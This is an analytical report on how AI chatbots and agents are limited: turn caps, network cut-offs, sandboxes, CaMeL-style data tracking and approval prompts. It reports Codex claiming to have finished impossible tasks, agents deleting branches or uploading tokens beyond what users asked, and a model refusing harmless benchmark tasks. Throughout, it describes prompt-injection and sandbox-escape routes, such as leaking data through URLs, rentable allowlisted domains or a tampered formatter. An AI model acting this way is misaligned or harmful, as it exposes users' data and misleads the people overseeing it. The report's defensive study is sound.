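An average can hide how unevenly a turn limit affects users. Suppose that out of 100 chats, 90 last 3 turns and 10 last 20 turns, for a total of 470 turns. A limit of 5 turns per chat leaves 270 + 50 = 320. That removes 32% of all turns and 75% of the turns in the long chats, although 90% of chats are unaffected. Turn counts are also a crude measure of value. Someone who asks 20 unrelated questions loses almost nothing by starting again, but someone refining a single document may lose most of the benefit.

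Business users complained about losing work to the limit in 2024, although it was much higher by then. In the forum thread *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* (Zhamatix, 2024), one person had been searching six months of emails with Microsoft's chatbot and was cut off just before getting the information they needed. Another had learned to stop early, ask for a document summarising the work so far, and start a new chat from it. These few complaints don't show how common such losses were.

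Microsoft had reported trouble in chats of about 15 questions or more, so the five-turn limit also ended many chats that would probably have been fine. But the journalist in Fortune's example had asked only "several questions" before Bing turned hostile. Since the fault was not yet fixed, it was reasonable to set the limit well below 15.

### From 5 turns to 30

Microsoft began raising the limit after four days.

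| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27–28 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The first reason Microsoft gave for raising the limit was user demand. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, the company described the original limit as a response to a handful of cases and acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back. It added one turn per session and said it was working on a responsible way to allow more.

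On 24 February, Microsoft doubled the original daily limit but left the session limit at six turns. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, said longer sessions first needed engineering changes, including a new tagging system and a new version of the standing instructions (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). If the tags marked who had produced each piece of text, they would have directly addressed the model's confusion.

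Microsoft's release notes of 3 March announced a counter showing users how many turns they had left, and changes to behaviour that had made some replies seem defensive or adversarial. The session limit rose to eight turns the next day, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). On 7 March, Parakhin wrote that this "seems to be holding up fine", in a message quoted by Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023). When the limit rose to ten a day later, another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, credited steady engineering progress (Digital Trends, 2023).

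The next two increases came on 14 and 27 March, according to Huculak's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). OnMSFT (2023) quotes a Microsoft executive confirming on 28 March that the second was complete. The session limit had quadrupled in 39 days. It reached 30 turns on 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). By then, Bing kept a history of each user's chats, and Microsoft let people reopen and continue conversations that had hit the old limit.

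### Pressure or repair

Microsoft may have raised the limit because users objected. The first limit met a backlash on social media, as noted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and Microsoft first raised it before announcing any of the engineering changes.

But I don't think complaints alone explain the pattern.

The limit looks mainly like a temporary measure that Microsoft relaxed as it fixed the problem with long chats. Microsoft had said from the start that it would explore raising the limit, and most of the increases followed changes to the system. If it had only wanted to quiet its critics, it could have removed the limit altogether. Instead, one increase added only a single turn, and Microsoft took 25 days to get back to 15 turns, the length at which it had first reported trouble. User demand probably affected how fast Microsoft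 raised the limit, and gave it a reason to fix long chats rather than do without them.

The evidence for the repair comes from Microsoft's own posts, which give the limits and the dates but not how often replies went wrong at each limit. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the fault had nearly disappeared by the end of March or Microsoft had become more willing to tolerate it.

Among Bing's rivals, OpenAI's ChatGPT had no fixed limit on turns per conversation, but Google capped the number of exchanges in its chatbot, Bard, when it opened to the public on 21 March 2023. Bing already allowed 15 turns by then.

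### How the limit ended

By September 2023, the session limit of 30 turns rarely stopped anyone. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," Parakhin wrote, in a message quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023). He said the limit now served mostly to slow down bots and to remind people to start a new chat when they changed the subject. Detecting a change of subject automatically would have required an extra call to the model, which would have made Bing slower. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) reports that some users had asked for 40 or 50 turns for research papers, so "nobody" was an exaggeration.

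Microsoft's formal account of its safeguards didn't reflect this change of purpose. After renaming the chatbot Copilot in November 2023, Microsoft still described the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift", its term for long chats going wrong.

The limits ended at different times for different customers. In January 2024, Microsoft dropped the daily limit for free users but kept watching for automated scraping, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). On 2 April, Microsoft (2024) announced that it was removing the daily and session limits for businesses that paid for Copilot for Microsoft 365, the version built into its office software. The change seems to have taken time to reach everyone, because Zhamatix's business was still hitting a limit on 10 May. People who used Copilot through a work account without the paid licence kept limits of 30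 turns per chat and 300 chats per day, according to Microsoft's *Features in Copilot*.

Competition may have mattered more at this stage. VentureBeat linked the April change to pressure from OpenAI, which offered unlimited free use of its older GPT-3.5 model. But Microsoft gave its paying customers a better model at the same time. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, about four times the older GPT-4 model's 32,768, so it could fit a much longer conversation, though it might not keep track of everything in it.

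The split between paying and non-paying users suggests that the remaining limit had more to do with computing cost than with safety. If 31-turn conversations had still been risky, a paid licence would have made them safer only to the extent that it came with a better model.

The session limit for ordinary consumers disappeared with less publicity. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* promoted extended spoken conversations with Copilot. Microsoft's description of the consumer version's safeguards, dated 10 November (Microsoft, 2026), doesn't include a turn limit. Copilot may instead suggest a break after long continuous use, but the user can ignore the suggestion.

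### Length limits on chatbots and agents today

Microsoft 365 Copilot still ends some long chats. According to an early 2026 reply in the forum thread that Zhamatix started, Microsoft doesn't publish the length at which this happens, and a company's administrators can't change it. The reply doesn't explain the limit, which might be a technical constraint on how much text the model can take in rather than a deliberate cap.

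A limit on the number of steps matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. Each turn in a chat requires a person to read a reply and type something, so a chatbot stops after each answer even without a turn limit. An agent can take hundreds of steps after one request, and coding agents now work alone for much longer than they used to. A step limit can serve both safety and cost. It guarantees that the agent will eventually stop, even if nobody is watching, and it keeps an agent that is stuck in a loop from running up a large bill.

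How a developer sets a limit gives some clue to its purpose. If the limit rises with the subscription price, it is probably there to control computing costs. It is more likely to be a safeguard if the developer raises it only after tests show that longer runs go well, as Microsoft said it did with its early Bing increases.

Copilot now includes an agent called Cowork, which drafts and sends emails, schedules meetings and manages files. As a safeguard, Microsoft says that Cowork checks in before taking sensitive actions. This gives some control over those actions but doesn't limit how long the agent may work between check-ins.

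## Cutting a coding agent off from the internet: OpenAI's Codex

A developer can limit what an agent can reach instead of how long it runs. OpenAI did this with the cloud version of its coding agent Codex, which it launched on 16 May 2025. Codex worked alone on each task, usually for 1 to 30 minutes, and users couldn't yet correct it along the way. But it had no internet access during that time.

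### The launch design

Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the container was online while it copied the user's code from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and installed the packages (ready-made software) that the project needed. OpenAI's system then cut the connection before the model took control. The model could edit files, run commands and test its work, but it couldn't reach any outside website or service. Afterwards, the user reviewed the changes and decided whether to keep them.

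This is a high level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the user mostly judges the result. OpenAI limited the agent's efficacy, meaning its direct impact on the world.

OpenAI cut off Codex's internet access partly to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a page of documentation might tell AI agents to send the user's code to a certain address. An offline agent can't load that page. It might still find such an instruction in the user's own code or an installed package, but it couldn't send anything out. Being offline also limits the agent's own mistakes, such as deleting data from a remote database or flooding a website with requests, and stops people from using Codex to attack other computers.

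Cutting off internet access doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent write a hidden weakness into the code, which the user can catch only by reading the changes. OpenAI also trained the model to ignore injections, and it ignored 98% of the attacks in OpenAI's tests. The cut-off would still prevent a leak in the other 2%.

### What an offline agent cannot do

If the agent needs a package halfway through a task that the user didn't install in advance, it can't download it. The user has to add the package to the setup script and start again. The agent also can't look up current documentation, so if a library has changed since the model was trained, it may write code for the old version. And it can't test code against a live service. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user's tests failed because the agent couldn't reach the server of Alpaca, a trading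 service.

OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how many more tasks Codex completes with internet access, so nobody outside the company can quantify how much less useful the agent is without it. The difference must vary a lot with the work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), its engineers mostly used the agent for repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things, reorganising code and writing tests. These need little beyond the code itself, so the lack of internet access would rarely hinder them.

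An agent that lacks something it needs might also hide the failure. In early testing, Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI trained it to admit when it couldn't complete a task, which raised the share of test cases where it did so from 15% to 85%. The tests covered missing files and similar surprises, not blocked connections specifically, but a failed download puts the agent in much the same position.

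OpenAI has since recovered some of the lost usefulness without opening the whole network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default searches an index of web pages that the company maintains instead of loading live pages, so the agent can read documentation while its commands stay offline. The indexed pages may still contain prompt injections, but an attacker can't change them just before the agent reads them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a similar arrangement for packages in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*. He found that the container where ChatGPT runs code blocks general internet access but lets two common package installers download through OpenAI's servers. Neither method helps the agent test code against a live service.

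### The change after 18 days

On 3 June 2025, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let users switch internet access on. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that access was "off by default" and that there were "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). According to the forum post *Codex Updates*, access was for installing and upgrading packages and running tests that need outside resources.

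Users could choose how much internet access to give Codex. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the settings, and the security company PromptArmor rated their risks in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026).

| Setting | What the agent can reach | PromptArmor's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing outside the container | Recommended setting |
| On, with the user's own list | Only the domains the user enters | Medium |
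| On, with "common dependencies" | 71 preset domains used for downloading and building software, plus any the user adds | High |
| On, unrestricted | Any domain | Critical |

A user who switches access on can also restrict the agent to read-only requests, which are meant to retrieve data rather than send it.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report. A user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report asks for a command to be run, supposedly to reproduce the bug, but the command uploads the latest change to the user's code to a server controlled by an attacker. The preset list would block this command because the server's domain isn't on it, and the read-only restriction would block it because it is an upload.

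But a determined attacker can get around both. A request to read a page can carry stolen text in the page's address, and the preset list includes azure.com, the domain of Microsoft's cloud service, where an attacker can rent a server. PromptArmor reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a leak from Codex this way, and that it still worked in May 2026. Willison had pointed out on the day of the change that any of the 71 domains might offer a way to leak data.

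Even a short list of trusted services carries some risk, because the list limits which services the agent can reach but not which accounts the agent uses there. An injected instruction can include the attacker's own key to an approved service, so that the agent uploads the user's files to the attacker's account.

The internet access setting applies to an environment, which a user can reuse for many tasks. If a user turns on unrestricted access to upgrade one package and forgets to turn it off, every later task in that environment will also have unrestricted access.

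### Sandboxing on the user's computer

Codex also runs on the user's own computer, as does Claude Code. There the agent works among the user's personal files, and both companies confine it with a sandbox. A program has to request access to files and the network from the operating system, and the sandbox is a set of rules about which requests to refuse. The rules also cover any programs that the agent's commands start.

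This is much firmer than instructing the model to leave certain files alone. A prompt injection might make the model ignore its instructions, but the operating system would still block the request.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that restricts both file and network access. Commands can read and write files in the current project folder but can't change files outside it. All network traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox, which checks each domain and prompts the user about new ones.

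Anthropic argues that restricting network access and restricting file access are each weak without the other. If the agent had free use of the network, an injection could make it read the user's login keys and send them to an attacker. If it had free use of the files, it could get network access by changing something that runs outside the sandbox, such as a script that the computer runs whenever the user opens a new terminal window.

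Codex lets commands read most of the computer but write only in the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026). OpenAI explains that compilers and other tools need files from all over the machine, so a stricter rule would break many ordinary tasks. Because this leaves passwords and keys readable, much of the protection depends on blocking network access. A user who turns on network access for commands exposes those passwords and keys.

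Even together, both halves leave gaps. In OpenAI's example, an agent tampers with a code formatter installed in the project folder, which the sandbox allows. If the user's editor runs the formatter on every save, the altered formatter then runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Codex protects some files of this kind, including the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, but it can't make the whole project read-only.

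The sandbox also doesn't cover every channel. PromptArmor says in April 2026 it reported an attack that took whole emails out of Codex in the default permission mode, without any action by the user. It doesn't explain in its post how the emails got out, but it warns that plugins, which connect Codex to services such as email, can bring in hostile instructions and carry data out.

### Fewer prompts inside the boundary

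Anthropic introduced its sandbox partly to reduce the approvals that programmers had come to give by reflex. With sandboxing on, commands run without a prompt unless they try to go outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%.

So limiting the agent's reach let Anthropic relax another limit, the requirement to stop and ask for approval. A person's approval adds little when a command can at worst damage files that are easy to restore. The prompts remain for commands that could publish something or delete a remote database, because approval adds more there.

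How much a cap on reach reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the alternative. A sandboxed agent is less useful than one with no limits, because it sometimes has to wait for access to a new domain. But it may well be more useful than an agent that can reach everything and asks permission for nearly every command. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company that won't let an agent run unchecked.

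However, the 84% is only a reduction in the number of prompts. Anthropic didn't report how much time its staff saved, or whether any of the eliminated prompts would have stopped a harmful command. It calls the reduction safe but doesn't say how many incidents occurred before and after. Its engineers may also do work that suits a sandbox unusually well.

### The default in late 2026

OpenAI's absolute ban on internet access for Codex lasted 18 days, but access has stayed off by default for much longer. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's *Cloud environments* still listed internet access as off by default for cloud tasks, and PromptArmor confirmed this in May. For Codex on the user's own computer, OpenAI wrote in November that commands still have no network access by default.

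The default internet setting for Codex's cloud version is less certain since OpenAI relaunched that product in the autumn. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a guide to the new version, mentions one preset for package installers and another for domains the user chooses, but it doesn't say which setting is the default.

Users wanted the option. Later in June 2025, the switch for internet access disappeared from some accounts, which in effect brought the ban back for a while. In the thread *Codex missing internet access controls*, one customer called internet access a "killer feature" and the only reason to choose Codex over its rivals. Another said Codex was "pretty useless" without it.

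The complaints in *Codex missing internet access controls* come from a few annoyed people, so they show that some customers would have left over a permanent ban, but not how many. No public evidence shows that OpenAI lost customers during the first 18 days. The company had launched Codex as an early preview and may have already planned to add access.

The default hasn't faced the same pressure, probably because anyone who dislikes it can change it. Competitors also limit internet access by default. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, runs behind a firewall that allows a recommended list of sites, according to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*. That is looser than Codex's original default. Since July 2025, users have been able to extend or shorten the list, or turn the firewall off, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). Anthropic's *Cloud environments*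 likewise describes a setting that allows or denies network access in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

How much the default protects people depends on how many users keep it, and OpenAI has published no figure for that. If 5% of users turn internet access on, the limit still covers nearly everyone, but if 80% do, it mainly covers people who never needed the internet for their work and so weren't affected by the limit.

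OpenAI's staff run Codex with limited internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The agent can reach an approved list of domains, some sites are blocked, and unfamiliar ones require approval, which a second AI model can give in some cases. OpenAI evidently finds a complete cut-off too restrictive for its own daily work and open access too risky. It also logs how often the network limits block the agent or prompt a user, but it hasn't released the numbers, which outsiders would need to judge how much the limits hinder the agent.

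Users can now give the cloud agent far more reach than it had at launch. In October 2026, the networking firm Tailscale explained how to connect Codex to a company's private network so that it can use internal services and test systems. Unless the company sets narrower rules, the agent can reach nearly everything on that network. On 2 December, OpenAI added a cloud browser and desktop that Codex can use to test the applications it builds, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI Codex 云端升级，可借助浏览器与桌面环境开发并测试应用*.

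Some newer safeguards are designed for agents that are online. CodeReport Global describes a way to store a password so that Codex sees only a placeholder. A separate program replaces the placeholder with the real password when a request goes to an approved site. An injected instruction could still misuse that site, but it couldn't make Codex reveal the password, because Codex never has it.

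## Restricting actions by what the agent has read: CaMeL and the Rule of Two

Codex's network cut-off applies to every command, whatever the agent has read. A designer can instead restrict an agent's actions only when hostile text might have influenced them. For example, an email assistant could act freely on its user's request but lose the ability to send messages once it opens an email from a stranger.

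These restrictions aim to stop prompt injection from doing serious harm. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak its user's data if it obeys an injected instruction. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak.

### An email assistant under the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

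- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta because it also covers damage that involves no leak, such as deleting a file. If a job needs all three properties, Meta's rule requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions.

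Meta's main example is an assistant that summarises new emails, searches the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could get it to forward private messages to the spammer.

Without property A, the assistant reads only emails from people the user trusts, such as close friends. It can search and answer those emails without supervision. But it can't summarise a message from a new customer or an airline, and those may be the emails the user most wants help with.

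Without property B, the assistant can't access the real inbox and might run only in a test environment. Losing that access removes most of the reason to have an email assistant. It could still answer a stranger's general question, but it couldn't look up what the user had promised that person last week.

Without property C, the assistant can read everything but can write only to trusted recipients, unless the user checks the draft first. Summaries and searches work as before. The user loses unattended replies to strangers and must spend time reading drafts. This is probably the smallest loss of the three.

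The best choice depends on the job. For an agent that changes code across a company's internal systems, Meta would filter out material from untrusted authors, because frequent approvals would slow the agent down too much. A designer can also split a job in two. The agent first does research on the open web without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connections before it opens any internal system.

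Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. An agent that satisfies it can still make mistakes or give a misleading answer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, security researcher Ariel Fogel calls the rule a helpful heuristic and says researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties present.

### How CaMeL works

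The Rule of Two restricts a whole session, even if the untrusted text is irrelevant to most of it. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data instead. An agent built this way can have all three properties, but the untrusted text it reads can't add actions to its plan.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

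1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, asks for a summary and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the records in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the records and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
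4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against a set of security policies and blocks calls that break them.

If one of the records contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider, the email won't be sent, because the program has no step that sends email and the instruction can't add one. The instruction could still cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary, but the summary would go only to Julie.

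The tags deal with a separate problem, which is that a permitted action might carry the wrong data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example from a similar system. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has also written. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

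{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

So the agent can't send that reply to Marco by itself. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have sent it without asking. A session-wide ban on sending would have stopped the reply in both cases.

### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Researchers run the tasks without attacks to measure usefulness, then hide hostile instructions in the data to measure security.

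Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran these tasks on five models with and without CaMeL. Dividing the tools among several cooperating agents barely changed the share of tasks the models solved without CaMeL, which averaged 71.7%, against 71.0% with a single agent.

| Model | Solved without CaMeL | Solved with CaMeL | Usefulness cost | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
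|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 51% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 45% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 52% | 2.1% |

With CaMeL, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded on any model. The two strongest models lost much less usefulness than the others, probably because they are better at writing a program that accounts for what might happen.

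The solve rates for Fable 5 are less certain than the rest. The model refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test, and the table counts only the 45 tasks without refusals. The difference between 91.1% and 84.4% is three tasks, which could easily be chance. Over all 97 tasks, Fable 5 solved 69.1% without CaMeL and 53.6% with it, a relative loss of 22%. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, the loss was 24% for Fable 5 and only 6% for GPT-5.5. A fair estimate for strong models is therefore a loss of 6% to 24%.

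Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its data policies, so their results don't include the effect of those policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company that wants protection against both unwanted actions and leaks would have to accept this further loss or find better policies.

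Small models do much worse with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, mostly small ones that could run on a user's own device. CaMeL and its policies reduced the average share of tasks solved from 59.4% with no defense to 24.9%, a relative drop of 58%. CaMeL also cut successful attacks from 2,322 to 20, out of 13,935 attempts.

CaMeL also takes more computation, because the models have to write, run and often repair a program. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the average task used 3.3 times as many tokens with CaMeL (93,700) as without it (28,000). The increase was smaller with the more capable GPT-4o. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens on the median task.

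### Which tasks fail

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in a colleague's email, the planning model can't specify the actions because they depend on an email it hasn't read. An ordinary agent would read the email and carry out the list, but an attacker could exploit an agent that follows instructions in emails. CaMeL therefore can't allow this kind of task without giving up some of its protection.

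Other tasks fail because something unexpected happens while the program is running. In some trials, one agent couldn't find data for the exact period or machine requested and returned data for a similar one. The program had no step to check for this, so it continued with the wrong data.

Small models often failed before they got that far. In 68% of attempts, Granite-4.2-8B did not produce a program that CaMeL could run.

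The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other events it might encounter. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 on AgentDojo. Frontier models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. Some small open-source models improved by up to 19%, so a fixed plan can also help a model that would otherwise stray from the task.

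Hostile content can't add a step to the program, but it can influence which existing branch runs by misleading the quarantined model about what is on the screen. The data policies are hard to apply to clicks, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's reading of the screen. Both checks can fail, so they don't give the same guarantee as the fixed plan.

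### Designs that cost less

To recover lost tasks, Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner read untrusted text when it has to. FIDES hides this text in variables, as CaMeL does, but the planner can open one. From then on, the system treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions unless a person approves them.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with PRUDENTIA, a planner that is given the security rules and designed to avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an emailed to-do list with ten items, the user is interrupted once instead of ten times, but has to check the email carefully because the agent will then treat all of it as trusted. With the model o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark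 and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 36.8 approvals and 75.7% for FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure the performance lost to these defences. Studies of defences like CaMeL, which report losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo, compare a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that can act without approval. In practice, many undefended agents need approval for each consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking for approval. With o3-mini, an undefended agent that needed approval for such actions finished 24.3% of tasks on its own, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%.

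By that measure, restricting actions by source makes the agent more useful. The argument is convincing for companies that would otherwise require approvals, but it doesn't help a developer whose rivals let agents run without approvals. Approvals can also catch ordinary mistakes that a check on the data's source will miss.

Xu and colleagues reduced the computation instead with a design called CapLite. Before reading any outside data, the model lists every action that would change something. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or destination. None of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, and the average task used 17,100 tokens, fewer than with no defence. But CapLite solved only 28.1% of tasks, little better than CaMeL. If a user asks it to pay a bill but doesn't give the amount, it has to ask for confirmation, which the test counted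 as a failure.

Some designs solve more tasks than CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports solving 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL, by letting the agent choose each action as it goes. CaMeL still had the lowest attack success rate in that comparison, with no successes in 629 attempts. Garby and colleagues built an agent that keeps its policy checks on and solves about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with the checks off. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. They also proved mathematically that their system tracks data correctly, after finding cases where CaMeL's tags miss that a value depends on a secret.

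### Use in products

No large company appears to have made the full CaMeL design a default in a product. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article written no earlier than April 2026, says that no mainstream agent software had adopted it. It adds that companies' trial projects fail when they restrict agents so tightly that the agents stop being useful.

Microsoft has gone furthest in offering something similar. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, which it added to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. They also have to label their data sources, because FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted and public. GitHub's command-line coding agent has an experimental switch for the same kind of control, but it covers only some tools.

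Google has put a looser version of CaMeL into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that checks each action the agent proposes and can veto those that don't serve the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. But the planning model still reads web pages, and the veto depends on a model's judgement. Chrome therefore loses CaMeL's guarantee, but its agent can react to what it finds.

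Chrome's design also limits which sites the agent may read and which it may act on during a task. Google at first built only a simpler version that tracked a single list of sites for both reading and acting, and planned to adjust it to reduce unnecessary friction for users.

The Rule of Two has spread more easily as advice. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), specialists from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tell companies not to combine the three capabilities in one agent. Companies need no new software to follow this advice, but nobody has published how many follow it.

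### Better-trained models

Training models to ignore prompt injections, as OpenAI did for Codex, has worked well enough to raise doubts about the need for structural limits. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without added defenses. Adding CaMeL therefore blocked no additional attacks, and it made the model fail 13 of the 84 tasks it could otherwise solve.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show immunity. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works, and participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. Similarly, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a recent model resisted every case taken from existing benchmarks but failed on some of the researchers' new ones. CaMeL let through fewer of the new cases than any other defence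 they tried.

An assistant that resists all 949 attacks in a test could still have a failure rate of up to 0.4%, which would mean following the instructions in about four of every 1,000 hostile emails. Greater capability alone may not lower that rate. In two families of small models, Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against the larger undefended models.

The disagreement is mostly about whether rare failures are acceptable. Microsoft argues that a model that is "good" at resisting is still not "deterministic", and that the agent only has to be wrong once. This is a strong reason to accept a loss of 6% to 24% when the agent can make large payments or change a company's live systems, but a weak one when the worst likely outcome is a restaurant booking that the user can cancel.

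Structural limits can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Marco's email to Alex contained no hidden instruction, so an agent trained to ignore injections might still have answered it with Priya's sales figures. OpenAI likewise advises companies to make sure their access controls still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

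## Asking a person before each action: Claude Code and Codex

CaMeL and the Rule of Two leave some actions for a person to approve. Claude Code originally asked for approval of nearly everything it did, which limited only its autonomy.

### The original rule

Claude Code originally defaulted to what is now Manual mode, which prompts the user before every file edit and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

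Anthropic keeps a log of the harm its agents have done or nearly done inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), these agents were trying to help but did more than the user wanted. In an example adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. A user who carefully read a prompt asking to approve that deletion could have stopped it.

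On the user's own computer, OpenAI's Codex asks for permission only when it needs to go outside its sandbox. OpenAI says the purpose is to let Codex edit source code without asking about every change. Codex therefore asks about exceptions, whereas Claude Code usually asked about ordinary work.

### How users got around the prompts

Anthropic provided the simplest way to avoid the prompts, a mode called "dangerously skip permissions" that runs nearly everything without one. By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off, Anthropic reported that August.

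Other users kept the prompts but gave the agent standing permissions. Of active Claude Code users in a terminal, 49.5% had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same, since a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

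The remaining way to avoid reviewing each action was to click "approve" without reading. Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August, up from 93% in March. A rate that high fits this habit but doesn't prove it, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

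*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, with some overlap, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

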